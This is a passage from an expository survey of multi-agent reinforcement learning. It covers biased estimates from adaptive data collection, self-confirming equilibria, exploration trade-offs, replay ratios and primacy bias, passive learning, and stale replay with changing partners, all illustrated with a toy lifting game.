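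Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that if a procedure for choosing among options meets two conditions, the expected average of each option's results, at any time fixed in advance, is at or below the option's true mean. The expected average equals the true mean only if an option's own results have no effect on how often the procedure chooses it. The first condition, *Exploit*, requires that if the procedure would choose an option, it would also choose it if the option's average so far were higher and everything else were the same. The second, *independence of irrelevant options*, requires that when the procedure passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks. With just two options, Exploit is enough.

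The proof uses the fact that the agent collects more data after a lucky start than after an unlucky one. The extra data pulls an average that started too high back down towards the truth, while one that started too low tends to stay too low.

Nie and colleagues also simulated a choice among three options with different average rewards. An agent that always chose the option with the highest average reward so far could get stuck on a worse option and keep underestimating the best one. This underestimate quickly disappeared when the agent used an *upper confidence bound* method, which favours rarely tried options, as in Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu's grid.

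Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the bias. If N is the number of times the agent tries an option and A is its average reward from that option, then

bias = −Cov(A, N) / E[N]

where Cov is the covariance and E[N] is the expected number of tries. In the ten-round example, the covariance is 2.20 and the expected number of lifts is 8.48, so the bias is −0.26. Pooling the individual lifts of all the agents would remove it, because agents with better results contribute more lifts. Developers with access to every agent's records can do this, but a single agent that has given up cannot.

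The bias can also be positive. Shin and colleagues show that this happens when good results cause data collection to stop early, or when someone picks an option because its results look good, provided nothing else about the procedure depends on the results. For example, if a partner joins a lift 50% of the time, an agent that keeps trying until the first success and then stops will estimate, on average, that the partner joins 69% of the time. Shin and colleagues call the earlier paper's title misleading because its theorem covers only an option and a stopping time that are both fixed in advance. They also prove that with lil'UCB, a widely studied method for finding the best option, the estimate for the option it reports is too high on average, though not in every run. Developers who keep only the best-looking partner from training may therefore find that it does worse in deployment than they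 expected, even if they underestimated the partners they dropped.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Such beliefs can last in what game theorists call a *self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993). Each player chooses the best action given its beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about everything else. A Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs about what other players would do in situations that never arise.

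Suppose the partner in the lifting game decides whether to join only after it sees the agent start to lift. An agent that believes the partner would join half the time works alone, so the partner never has to decide. Even if the partner would always join, the agent sees the same data as it would with an unreliable partner, so more data from the same behaviour cannot reveal the mistake.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) applies the same reasoning to economic policy. A government that adopts a bad policy because of a false belief will eventually see from the results that it was wrong, but one that fails to adopt a good policy because of a false belief gets no such results. In one example, a policymaker keeps inflation high in the mistaken belief that lowering it would raise unemployment. The policymaker gets a payoff of 1, while low inflation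 would have given 3.

The article also reports evidence from ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. Second players knowingly gave up money by rejecting unfair offers. First players lost three to five times as much by making offers that were not the most profitable, which they could have discovered only by trying other offers. Subjects typically played only about ten rounds, so they had little reason to experiment.

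Knowing a partner's rewards can sometimes replace experience of its behavior. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) refined self-confirming equilibrium to account for what players know about one another's payoffs. An agent that knows its partner also gains from a completed lift can work out that the partner will join, without having seen it do so. This works only if the agent is right about the partner's rewards and the partner acts on them.

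### Untested punishments

False beliefs about punishment can be especially hard to correct, because when a threat works, no one sees whether it would be carried out. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) analyzes which of these beliefs would survive among rational, patient people. If a society taught that lightning strikes criminals, for example, young people would commit a few crimes, see that lightning did not strike them, and stop believing it.

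The Code of Hammurabi, a set of laws from ancient Babylon, relied on a belief that is harder to test. An accused person had to jump into a river and was judged guilty if they drowned. If they survived, they were judged innocent and the accuser was put to death. Potential criminals could learn from experience that crime led to punishment, so crime stayed rare and accusers seldom had a chance to act. *Superstition and Rational Learning* argues that even a patient accuser would therefore have little reason to risk a false accusation to find out whether the river spared the innocent, because the knowledge would rarely be useful. False beliefs can thus last longer when they concern situations two departures from normal play rather than one.

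An agent's own punishments can also go untested. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives a toy example rather than an experimental result. In it, training settles on cooperation backed by a *grim trigger*, a policy of cooperating until the other side defects once and then punishing it forever. If nobody defects, the agent never carries out the punishment, so training does not select against excessive harshness.

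In the lifting game, suppose an agent trains only with steady partners and learns to lift until its partner fails once, then to work alone forever. It earns 4 per round in training, as would a more forgiving agent. So would an agent that responded to a failure by wrecking its partner's work. If the grim agent then meets a partner that joins 90% of the time, it has an 88% chance of giving up within 20 rounds, after which it earns 3 per round instead of 3.6. (With a neural network, updates elsewhere may change the untested response, but the training rewards give no guarantee that it will improve.)

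Random moves by the partner can help here, although they also make the partner look less reliable. If a partner that otherwise always joins acts at random in 10% of rounds, it fails to join in 5%, so about 40% of ten-round episodes contain at least one failure. The agent then experiences the consequences of its response to that failure. Developers could use these failures to train the response but exclude them from the estimate of how often partners join.

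### How much exploration is enough

More trial lifts reduce the chance of abandoning a good partner. If the agent decides after 10 lifts instead of 2, the probability that it wrongly gives up on the partner that joins 90% of the time falls from 19% to 7%. The probability is 4% with 20 lifts and 0.5% with 40. Trials with this partner bring more reward than working alone, but each trial with an erratic partner reduces the agent's reward by 1 on average, so 40 trials reduce it by about 40.

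The agent can also keep exploring after it has decided. Suppose it has had one success and one failure with the good partner, so its estimate is 2. It needs 5 more lifts on average to raise the estimate above 3. With ε-greedy exploration and ε = 0.1, it lifts in 5% of rounds, so this takes about 100 rounds. If the partner is erratic, the same exploration lowers the agent's average reward by 0.05 per round for as long as it continues.

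An upper confidence bound method tests an action more when the evidence about it is weak. Suppose the agent adds 2√(log t / N) to its estimate for lifting, where t is the current round and N is the number of lifts so far, and lifts when the sum exceeds 3, the known reward for working alone. After two failures at the start, it tries lifting again at around round 90. If 40 lifts have averaged 2, it does not lift again until about round 22,000. With an erratic partner whose average stays near 2, it lifts about 55 times in a million rounds, whereas the ε-greedy agent lifts about 50,000 times.

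Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to deal with the partner. Suppose the agent has trained on the skewed mix with 60% erratic partners. Lifting with a new partner then appears to earn 2.8, so one test gives up 0.2. The partner joins with probability 70%, and if it does, lifting appears to earn 3.14. The expected gain from the test is therefore 0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0.1 in each later round, which makes up for the initial loss after about two rounds.

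Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 article studies the same trade-off for ideal Bayesian agents. Each agent chose between a familiar option with a known payoff of 0 and a new one that paid 1 or −1. Some agents wrongly expected the new option to be better, and others wrongly expected it to be worse. The table shows how often they chose the better option, with later rounds discounted by γ.

| True average of new option | Average the agent expected | γ | Wrongly optimistic agent | Wrongly pessimistic agent |
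|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 from zero | 0.2 on the wrong side | 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 from zero | 0.2 on the wrong side | 0.9 | 39% | 51% |
| 0.5 from zero | 0.5 on the wrong side | 0.5 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5 from zero | 0.5 on the wrong side | 0.9 | 48% | 0% |
| 0.9 from zero | 0.2 on the wrong side | 0.9 | 71% | 97% |

Impatient pessimists never tried the new option. Patient ones tried it if their pessimism was mild, and they could do better than the optimists because the option they were testing was the better one, while the optimists had to keep choosing a worse option to learn that it was worse. Unwarranted distrust can therefore last longer than unwarranted trust without always leading to worse results.

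Exploration can also support a false belief if it changes too little at once. In another example from the 2009 article, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. If one country stops, the investor moves everything to the other, so ending monopolies appears to reduce welfare to zero. If both countries stopped, the investor would stay, and welfare in each would be 4, compared with an average of 3.3 for a country that grants a monopoly. Repeated tests in one country at a time would never reveal this.

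## Learning quickly from few encounters

Every encounter takes time and may reduce the agent's reward, so developers try to make agents learn from as few as possible. An agent has higher *sample efficiency* if it needs less experience to reach a given level of performance. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) compares training methods by how much experience they need to do this. To reduce that amount, developers can have the agent make more updates on the data it already has, let several agents learn from one another's data, or train a model of the environment and let the agent practise on its predictions.

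The *replay ratio*, or update-to-data ratio, is the number of updates an agent makes per step of new experience. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy methods typically keep it at 1 or below to avoid overfitting, but ratios of about 20 have become popular. An agent that learns faster forms its policy earlier in training, when its partners may still be beginners.

### Beginners and experts

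Suppose the agent in the lifting game meets the same partner in every round. The partner is learning too, and its chance of joining rises steadily from 50% to 90% over the first 1,000 rounds, then stays at 90%. An agent that lifts for 100 rounds and then settles on a policy has seen its partner join 52% of the time. Lifting appears to earn 2.08, so the agent works alone. An agent that lifts for 10,000 rounds before settling has seen its partner join 88% of the time, so it values lifting at 3.52 and keeps lifting. An agent that averages all its results needs at least 1,333 rounds to reach the right decision.

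Changing only the replay ratio can have the same effect. Suppose an agent starts by assuming that lifting earns 4 and has a learning rate of 0.001. If it makes one update per result, its estimate falls to about 3.30 on average and then recovers as the partner improves, so the agent never stops lifting. If it makes ten updates per result, its estimate falls below 3 after about 73 rounds and it stops lifting. Its estimate would have risen back above 3 around round 725 if it had continued, but because it stopped, it never sees the partner improve.

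A learned model doesn't help with this. If an agent trains its model on 100 rounds with a beginner, the model can generate a million more rounds, but they will all be with a beginner.

### The primacy bias

Neural networks can also learn poorly from later data even when they have plenty of it. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) described *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They tested it with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates their values.

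In their most extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. Normal training followed, with one update per step, but the agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. Penalising large network weights, a common remedy for overfitting, didn't help at any of the 11 strengths they tried.

In a second test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to an agent with fresh networks, and this new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected useful data but could not learn from it.

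Their remedy is to *reset* the networks periodically, replacing some or all of the weights with new random ones while keeping the buffer. For SAC, they reset all the weights every 200,000 steps. The table shows scores on ten control tasks, averaged over the middle half of the runs. The maximum score is about 1,000.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
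| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Every increase in the replay ratio lowered the score without resets, but with resets the best ratio was 32 updates per step. At one update per step, resets may have lowered the score somewhat, although the confidence intervals overlap. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the last layer of a different agent raised its score from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human performance.

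Emptying the buffer at each reset made performance much worse. But a buffer that keeps everything also keeps the experience with beginners. Suppose the agent in the lifting game has lifted in every round and relearns from its whole buffer after a reset at round 1,000. The partner joined in 70% of those rounds, so lifting appears to earn 2.8 and the agent works alone, although the partner now joins 90% of the time. If the reset came at round 2,000 instead, lifting would appear to earn 3.2 and the agent would lift. An agent that gave up at round 73 has only early rounds in its buffer, so no reset would make it lift again.

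### Why high replay ratios fail

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the extreme test on a simpler task, with 1,000 steps of early experience and up to 100,000 updates. Their agents could still learn afterwards, but slowly, and some got stuck. The critic's value estimates had grown enormously, even for the situations and actions in its training data. A network that had only overfitted would have estimated those values correctly.

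Hussing and colleagues suggest that runaway growth in the critic's value estimates starts with actions the agent has never tried. The critic learns partly from its own estimate for the next action, so if it overestimates an untried action, the error spreads to familiar ones, and the optimiser's momentum amplifies it. When they made the actor stay close to actions in the buffer, the estimates grew much less. Rescaling the critic's internal features to a fixed length stopped the runaway growth completely in this test. On a wider set of control tasks, rescaling with 8 updates per step did about as well as resets with 32.

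The environment did not change in either study, so the early data were limited but not out of date. The experiments show that heavy reuse can stop a network from learning, but they do not measure the further harm when early data describe a partner that has since improved.

Later studies have supported both resets and the runaway-value explanation. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) used resets to train agents with about ten times as many updates as usual. *FIRE* (2026) proposes reinitialising networks more selectively, which matched or beat full resets at high replay ratios.

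In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 612 runs with very wide networks and between 2 and 16 updates per step. Some critics kept learning with more than three quarters of their units inactive, which many researchers had treated as a sign of failure. Rapid growth in value estimates was a better warning. How fast the estimates grew over the first 10,000 steps of learning predicted which of two runs would diverge first in 78% of comparable pairs on one task and 98% on another. In a further test, none of the 32 runs with normalised critic layers diverged, compared with 17 of 32 without normalisation, but normalisation lowered the median return.

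Unpredictable partners may make the primacy bias worse. Random variation averages out if the agent weights all its experience equally, but a network with a primacy bias gives early results too much weight. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three control tasks. The noisier the observations, the larger the advantage of resets over plain SAC on a score that adjusts for difficulty. The advantage did not grow with noise in the agent's actions, and in the hardest settings runaway values were again the main cause of failure. They did not directly test whether the networks gave early results too much weight.

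The best ratio also depends on the task. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports that more reuse consistently helped in the Atari game *BankHeist*, but performance in *Breakout* peaked at a low ratio.

There is less evidence from training with several learners. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams for battles in the game StarCraft II, where one update per episode is usual. Two or four updates generally made learning faster, but teams performed poorly with more updates in the task where they tried this. With one of the three methods they tested, four updates seemed to trap the team in a worse policy on two of the six tasks. Resets made little difference at one or four updates and caused a collapse at 16. Xu and colleagues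 think their agents needed resets less because their networks had memory, which kept more units active. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) warns that agents that learn together may also overfit to early patterns of coordination. In the lifting game, that early pattern could be working alone.

### Learning from another agent's experience

Data that are enough for one agent to learn from may not be enough for another. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, only the active agent played, but both it and the passive agent learned from its experience, in the same batches and order. The two had the same design but different random starting weights. The passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps,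 the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested several explanations. Passive agents often overestimated values, so the researchers trained them on the active agents' learning targets instead. This removed the overestimates, but most of the performance gap remained in all but the easiest games. More updates made the passive agents worse, so too little training did not cause the gap.

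The variety of actions in the data mattered more. Passive agents came closer to active ones when the active agents made more random moves. Randomness in the game itself did not help, because it did not add new actions to the data. A larger buffer mostly delayed the failure.

In another test, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on new data that the original generated. The copy started with the same good policy that produced the data, yet its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. Its performance also collapsed when it learned only to predict the returns in the data, without using its own estimates as targets.

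These results point to errors about actions that are rare in the data, whose values a network has to guess from more common cases. An active agent that overestimates an action will take it and discover the mistake, but a passive agent will not. In line with this explanation, wider networks had smaller gaps between active and passive agents on simple control tasks. Passive agents also did as well as active ones when they shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network.

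Suppose an active agent in the lifting game can see its partner's type. It lifts with steady partners, works alone beside erratic ones, and explores with ε = 0.1. Lifts with steady partners make up 76% of its rounds, and lifts with erratic partners only 1%. A passive agent's network might wrongly generalise from steady partners and value lifting with erratic ones above 3. If the active agent made that mistake, it would lift with erratic partners in 19% of rounds and soon correct its estimate. The passive agent would still see such lifts in only 1% of the rounds it learns from.

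The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. This may explain why Nikishin and colleagues' fresh agent learned successfully from a failing agent's replay buffer, since it also went on to collect its own data.

Agents can therefore benefit from sharing data if they all keep acting. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent on its own experience and that of its teammates. If agent k took action a after observation o, agent i gives that experience the importance weight

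πᵢ(a | o) / πₖ(a | o)

If agent i lifts 80% of the time and agent k 20%, each of k's lifts counts four times and each round k spends alone counts as a quarter of a round. Agents that shared data needed up to 70% fewer steps than agents trained with the comparison methods. Like separate policies for exploring and performing, these weights do not correct for a different mix of partners.

### One dataset for every player

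*Policy space response oracles* (PSRO) is a training method for games that uses a lot of experience. Each player keeps a collection of policies and chooses among them with certain probabilities. In each iteration, every player trains a new policy as the best reply to the others' current mix and adds it to its collection. The method then recalculates the probabilities.

Players normally train their replies in separate games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead collect one set of games between the players' current strategy mixes and use it to train every player's reply. In their two-player poker experiments, this reduced the training games over 100 iterations from 2 million to 1 million.

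Each player then has to learn a new policy from data its old policies produced, much like a passive agent. This did little harm in Kuhn poker, a game so small that the data covered every situation and action. In the larger Leduc poker, the players stopped improving while they were still much more exploitable than players trained with ordinary PSRO. The researchers tried three remedies.

The first remedy lets a new policy differ from the current mix only where there is enough data. This helped, but results remained well short of ordinary PSRO, even though the researchers chose the best data threshold at every iteration, which would be impractical in normal use. In the lifting game, if both players currently work alone, the dataset contains no lifts, so this rule would keep them working alone.

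Another remedy is to add exploration while collecting data. Each player follows its current mix with probability 1 − δ and an exploration policy with probability δ. Random exploration gave moderate improvements with δ at 0.1, but results were worse than with no remedy when δ was above 0.4. Random exploration also makes partners look less reliable, as random moves do in the lifting game. Targeted exploration instead uses the reply that each player is currently training, so the data include the opponent's likely behavior after its next update. With δ at 0.5, targeted exploration came close to matching ordinary PSRO while using half as many training games. It also did about as well as ordinary PSRO in three simulated movement games.

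The last remedy is to train separate replies every tenth or thirtieth iteration and use shared data the rest of the time. Separate training every tenth iteration, combined with targeted exploration, matched ordinary PSRO in Leduc poker. With two players, this schedule takes 55% of the usual number of training games. These results are all averages over only three runs.

For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Bighashdel and colleagues give a guarantee for the exploration methods. If each reply is within ε of the best reply to the exploring opponent, then neither player can gain more than

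ε + 2Rδ

by changing policy at the end, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. With δ at 0.5, the bound is at least R, which is already the most anyone could gain, so it guarantees nothing for the setting that worked best. The proof also seems to treat exploration as one random choice per game, although players explore at every decision. With δ at 0.1, a player that makes three decisions has a 27% chance of exploring at least once.

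### Slow learners lead and fast learners follow

If two agents adapt to each other, the difference in their learning speeds can determine what both learn. A slow partner looks almost fixed to a fast learner, so the fast learner settles on its best reply before the partner changes much. The slow learner then mostly sees replies to its own policy.

Game theorists describe this kind of relationship as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. If r(x) is the follower's best reply to the leader's policy x, the leader should maximise

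f₁(x, r(x))

where f₁ is the leader's reward. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) proves that if the follower always plays a best reply, at least compared with similar policies, a leader that allows for this will almost surely converge to a locally optimal solution. The follower does not have to finish learning after each of the leader's updates. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023) describes a *two-timescale* method in which both learn at once, but the follower's learning rate is so much higher that it keeps up with the leader. In these methods, the leader's update takes the follower's response into account.

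Simple learners that ignore each other's responses can also end up leading or following. Suppose two players in the lifting game get the original rewards and explore with ε = 0.1. The first starts out lifting and estimates its value at 4. The second starts out working alone, estimates the value of lifting at 2, and has a learning rate of 0.1. Exploration makes the second player lift in 5% of rounds, and it earns 3.8 on average in those rounds. It needs about 8 of these lifts, or 160 rounds, to learn that lifting is better.

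Meanwhile, the lifter earns only 0.2 per lift. If its learning rate is also 0.1, its estimate drops below 3 after three lifts, and both players end up working alone for 3. If its learning rate is 0.001, it would take about 320 rounds to stop lifting. The loner starts lifting well before then, and both players get 4 per round once exploration ends. The slow lifter forgoes about 430 in rewards while it waits, which it recovers in about 430 rounds after exploration ends. Slow learning helps only a player that starts with a good policy. If the loner were the slow learner, the lifter would stop lifting and both would work alone.

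The two players also see different data. The fast learner sees its partner lift in 95% of rounds throughout. The slow learner sees its partner lift in 5% of the first 160 rounds and 95% of later ones, so over 10,000 rounds more than 98% of its data comes from rounds after its partner has adapted to it.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies the same structure in any training set-up with a slow outer learner and a fast inner one. For example, a curriculum that trains a student fully on each proposed task is the leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies decision-makers whose rules cause people to change their behaviour, and shows that a decision-maker can choose how often to update its rule based on the equilibrium it wants to reach.

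When agents learn at different speeds, it can be harder to guarantee that their learning will converge. Sayin and Cetiner (2021), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, prove convergence for two opponents that learn at different rates, provided the discount factor is less than the product of the ratios between their learning rates. If the rates are equal, the product is 1 and the result covers every discount factor below 1. As the rates move apart, the result covers only players that give less weight to future rewards.

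## Replaying experience of partners who have since changed

An agent with a replay buffer learns from several past versions of its partner at once. If the partner has since improved or got worse, some of that experience is stale because it shows how the partner used to respond. Some methods correct for this or discard the old data. Others keep old partners on purpose, which in some tests greatly improves the final agent.

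### A mixture of past partners

Let πₖ be the agent's policy at step k, μₖ its partner's policy, and dₖ(s) the probability that the agent was in state s at that step. Among the stored records in which the agent took action a in state s, the partner's response b appears on average with frequency

P(b | s, a) = Σₖ wₖ · μₖ(b | s), where wₖ is proportional to dₖ(s) · πₖ(a | s)

The sum runs over the steps in the buffer, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. If the partner has kept the same policy, every μₖ is equal and the weights make no difference. This is why off-policy learning still works when only the agent has changed. An earlier version of the agent may have lifted more or less often, but each of its lifts is still a valid sample of the reward for lifting. In longer games, Q-learning takes the value of later actions from its current estimates, so the earlier version's later actions don't matter.

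If the partner has changed, the formula gives an average that includes policies the partner no longer follows. In the lifting game, suppose half of the stored lifts come from when the partner joined 50% of the time, and half from now, when it joins 90% of the time. The partner joined in 70% of the stored lifts, so lifting appears to earn 2.8 and the agent works alone for 3, even though lifting would now earn 3.6. The agent chooses correctly only once more than 62.5% of the stored lifts are recent.

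The weights wₖ can make this take longer than the size of the buffer suggests. Suppose a buffer of 10,000 rounds is full of experience from when both sides acted at random, so the agent lifted in half of the rounds. The partner then starts joining 90% of the time. If the agent still lifted in half of the rounds, it would need 6,250 new rounds to pass the threshold. But it has learned to work alone, and with ε at 0.1 it lifts in only 5% of rounds, so it needs about 9,430. A buffer of 1,000 rounds would reduce this to about 940, but the estimate would then rest on only about 75 lifts and have a standard error of about 0.2.

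Stale data also make an agent slow to notice that a partner has become less reliable. If the partner's joining rate falls from 90% to 50%, an agent with the larger buffer mistakenly keeps lifting for about 3,750 more rounds. As in other cases of misplaced trust, the agent corrects this mistake sooner than it would correct misplaced distrust.

### How much change a buffer can tolerate

Old data do little harm if the partner has barely changed since the agent stored them. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, make this precise for repeated games between two learners. Each player stores the rewards of its last K rounds, averages them for each action, and moves probability towards actions with above-average rewards. In one version, the update is

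π(a) ← π(a) + α · ([r̄(a) − r̄]₊ − π(a) · Σ [r̄(a′) − r̄]₊)

Here r̄(a) is the average stored reward for action a, r̄ is the average over all actions, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The players need a buffer because [x]₊ keeps upward errors and discards downward ones. In matching pennies, where each player wins or loses 1, both actions earn 0 on average at equilibrium. But the positive part of a single reward averages 0.5, so a player that used one reward at a time would keep adjusting to noise.

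With learning rate α, no action's probability can change by more than αC in one round, where C depends on the number of actions and the range of payoffs. The oldest record in a buffer of K rounds therefore comes from a policy whose probabilities differ from the current ones by at most KαC. Zhang and colleagues prove that the players follow the intended learning path as K grows without limit while αK shrinks to zero. The buffer must be long enough to average out chance, and learning must be slow enough that partners hardly change within it. Their matching pennies runs used K = 1,000 and α = 0.00001. With two actions and a payoff range of 2, C is about 4, so a partner's probabilities could have changed by at most about 4 percentage points over the length of the buffer.

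The improving partner in the lifting game changes much faster, with its joining rate rising from 50% to 90% over 1,000 rounds. Even if the agent lifts every time, the average joining rate in a buffer of only 200 rounds is 86% at the end of the rise, when the partner's actual rate is 90%.

An average over all past experience adapts even more slowly. Zhang and colleagues point out that after a change, its bias falls to 1/(n + 1) of its original size only after n times as many steps as came before the change. This is why, in the earlier example, an agent that had lifted 1,000 times with a random partner needed 1,667 more lifts before it valued lifting above 3.

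They also tested their method on rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that kept shifting. Two versions of the method stayed close to equilibrium throughout. Cross learning, a standard method without a buffer, did worse than random play after 2.1 million steps because it had almost stopped trying some actions. The methods used different update rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the buffer, but it shows that an agent can use replay and still follow a changing game.

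### Reweighting the partner's actions

Deep multi-agent learning usually needs larger buffers and faster updates than this. Early researchers either kept only recent experience or switched replay off, which wastes data and can make training unstable. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) proposed two ways to keep the old data.

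The first uses importance weights. For an agent that observes the full state, the best achievable value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · [r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, b) · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here b stands for the actions of all partners together. While the agents learn, μ is the only part of the environment that changes. Writing f(b) for the bracket, the average under the new policy is therefore a weighted average under the old one:

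Σ_b μ_old(b | s) · [μ_new(b | s) / μ_old(b | s)] · f(b) = Σ_b μ_new(b | s) · f(b)

When the agent stores a record, it also stores the probability with which its partners chose their actions. When it replays the record, it looks up the probability of the same actions under the partners' current policies and multiplies the squared error in its update by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. This requires access to the partners' policies, which developers have when they train all the agents but nobody has for a human partner.

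Lifts recorded when the partner joined half the time get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the partner joined and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it did not. The weighted average reward is 0.5 × 1.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 3.6, which is correct.

Weighting the old records makes the estimate noisier. When weights average 1, a common measure of the effective amount of data is the number of records divided by the mean squared weight. Here that mean is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, so 1,000 old lifts are worth about 610 new ones. If the outcome depends on ten such partners who act independently, their weights multiply and the mean square is 1.64¹⁰, or about 140. Then 10,000 old records are worth only about 71 new ones. All ten partners joined in only one old record in 1,024, and each such record has a weight of 357.

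Foerster and colleagues limited the damage by clipping the weights to between 0.01 and 2. They also took the (n − 1)th root of each weight, where n is the number of agents, and divided the weights by their running average. The root keeps the weights from spreading out, but it removes much of the correction. If each partner used to join half the time and now joins 90% of the time, square roots raise each one's apparent joining rate from 50% to 75% when there are two partners, and fourth roots raise it to only 63% when there are four.

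### Telling the agent how old the data are

The second remedy labels the old data without altering it. If the value function took the partners' policies as inputs, the same inputs would always have the same value, and old records would remain correct for the policies the partners had at the time. A neural network has far too many weights to use as input, but the agent only needs to distinguish the policies that occur in its buffer. Foerster and colleagues therefore added the training iteration and the exploration rate ε at the time to each observation, and they call this pair of numbers a *fingerprint*.

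In the lifting game, an agent with fingerprints can learn that lifting earned 2 early in training and earns 3.6 now, and then act on the current value. The fingerprint shows the agent its partner's stage of learning, which would otherwise be hidden. Weng and Lee similarly gave their 900 agents the temperature and a measure of training progress.

If the agent stored its values in a table, labelling each experience with a fingerprint of its training stage would be no better than discarding old data, because each label would have its own entry. The labels help when the agent uses a network, which can carry over what stays the same, such as how to move around the map, and adjust for what changes. However, a fingerprint only identifies a stage of one training run, so it gives the finished agent no way to recognise that a new human partner plays like a beginner.

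### Results in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies in battles in the video game StarCraft, three soldiers against three and five against five. A separate learner controlled each soldier on one side and saw only part of the map, while the game's built-in program controlled the enemy. The value function in that setting depends on the partners' policies in further ways that the weights do not correct for, so weighting is only approximate. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500 of 2,500 episodes. Some agents had recurrent networks, which carry a memory through each episode, and others had feed-forward networks without memory.

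Plain replay did better than no replay in every case, although the buffer was full of experience with teammates whose behaviour had since changed. Agents without replay overfitted to their current behaviour once exploration became rare, and losing variety in the data did more harm than training on stale data.

Weighting improved only slightly on plain replay, and only in feed-forward networks. Foerster and colleagues found that as exploration declined, most weights shrank to about ε or less, so a few records dominated learning. Taking roots of the weights may also have left much of the bias in place. Fingerprints greatly improved the feed-forward agents, and combining fingerprints with weighting brought no further benefit.

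Recurrent networks gained less, and in the three-against-three battles neither remedy helped them. A recurrent network can often infer the age of a record from the episode itself, because an episode full of aimless movement must come from early in training. A simple linear model trained to predict the exploration rate from the memory of a recurrent network without fingerprints did so reasonably well.

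Other methods change how agents sample or use old records. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes *concurrent experience replay trajectories*, in which all the agents draw experience from the same period at the same time. Their updates then reflect the same stage of one another's learning, though the data are still old. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) applies lenient learning to replay, so that bad outcomes from the buffer count for less at first. This suits partners who have improved since, but if a partner has got worse, the agent takes longer to notice.

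### Replay in pricing games

Replay can also change how learners treat competitors. *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay* (Han, 2025) studied two simulated firms that repeatedly set prices. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.93. Both firms earn more at the higher price, but each can gain temporarily by undercutting the other. The profit ratio is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits.

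Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that firms using tabular Q-learning, which learns from each period once, reached ratios between 60% and 90% without communicating. Han's deep Q-learning firms, which sampled uniformly from a buffer of 2,000 periods, instead settled near the competitive price.

Han suggests that neural networks adapt faster than tables, and that random sampling breaks up the sequences through which the firms might coordinate. The experiment changed the network and the replay method together, so it cannot separate their effects. Stale data are an unlikely explanation, because the buffer covered only about 0.2% of a run of roughly a million periods. When Han made some stored periods more likely to be drawn, tabular learners reached an average ratio of 83% in one setting and mostly fell below competitive profits in another.

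Han also paired tabular learners from separate runs, and they consistently earned less than learners that had trained together. Each had learned to deal with one particular rival, so even up-to-date data about that rival were of little use against the next one.

### Fictitious play and its neural form

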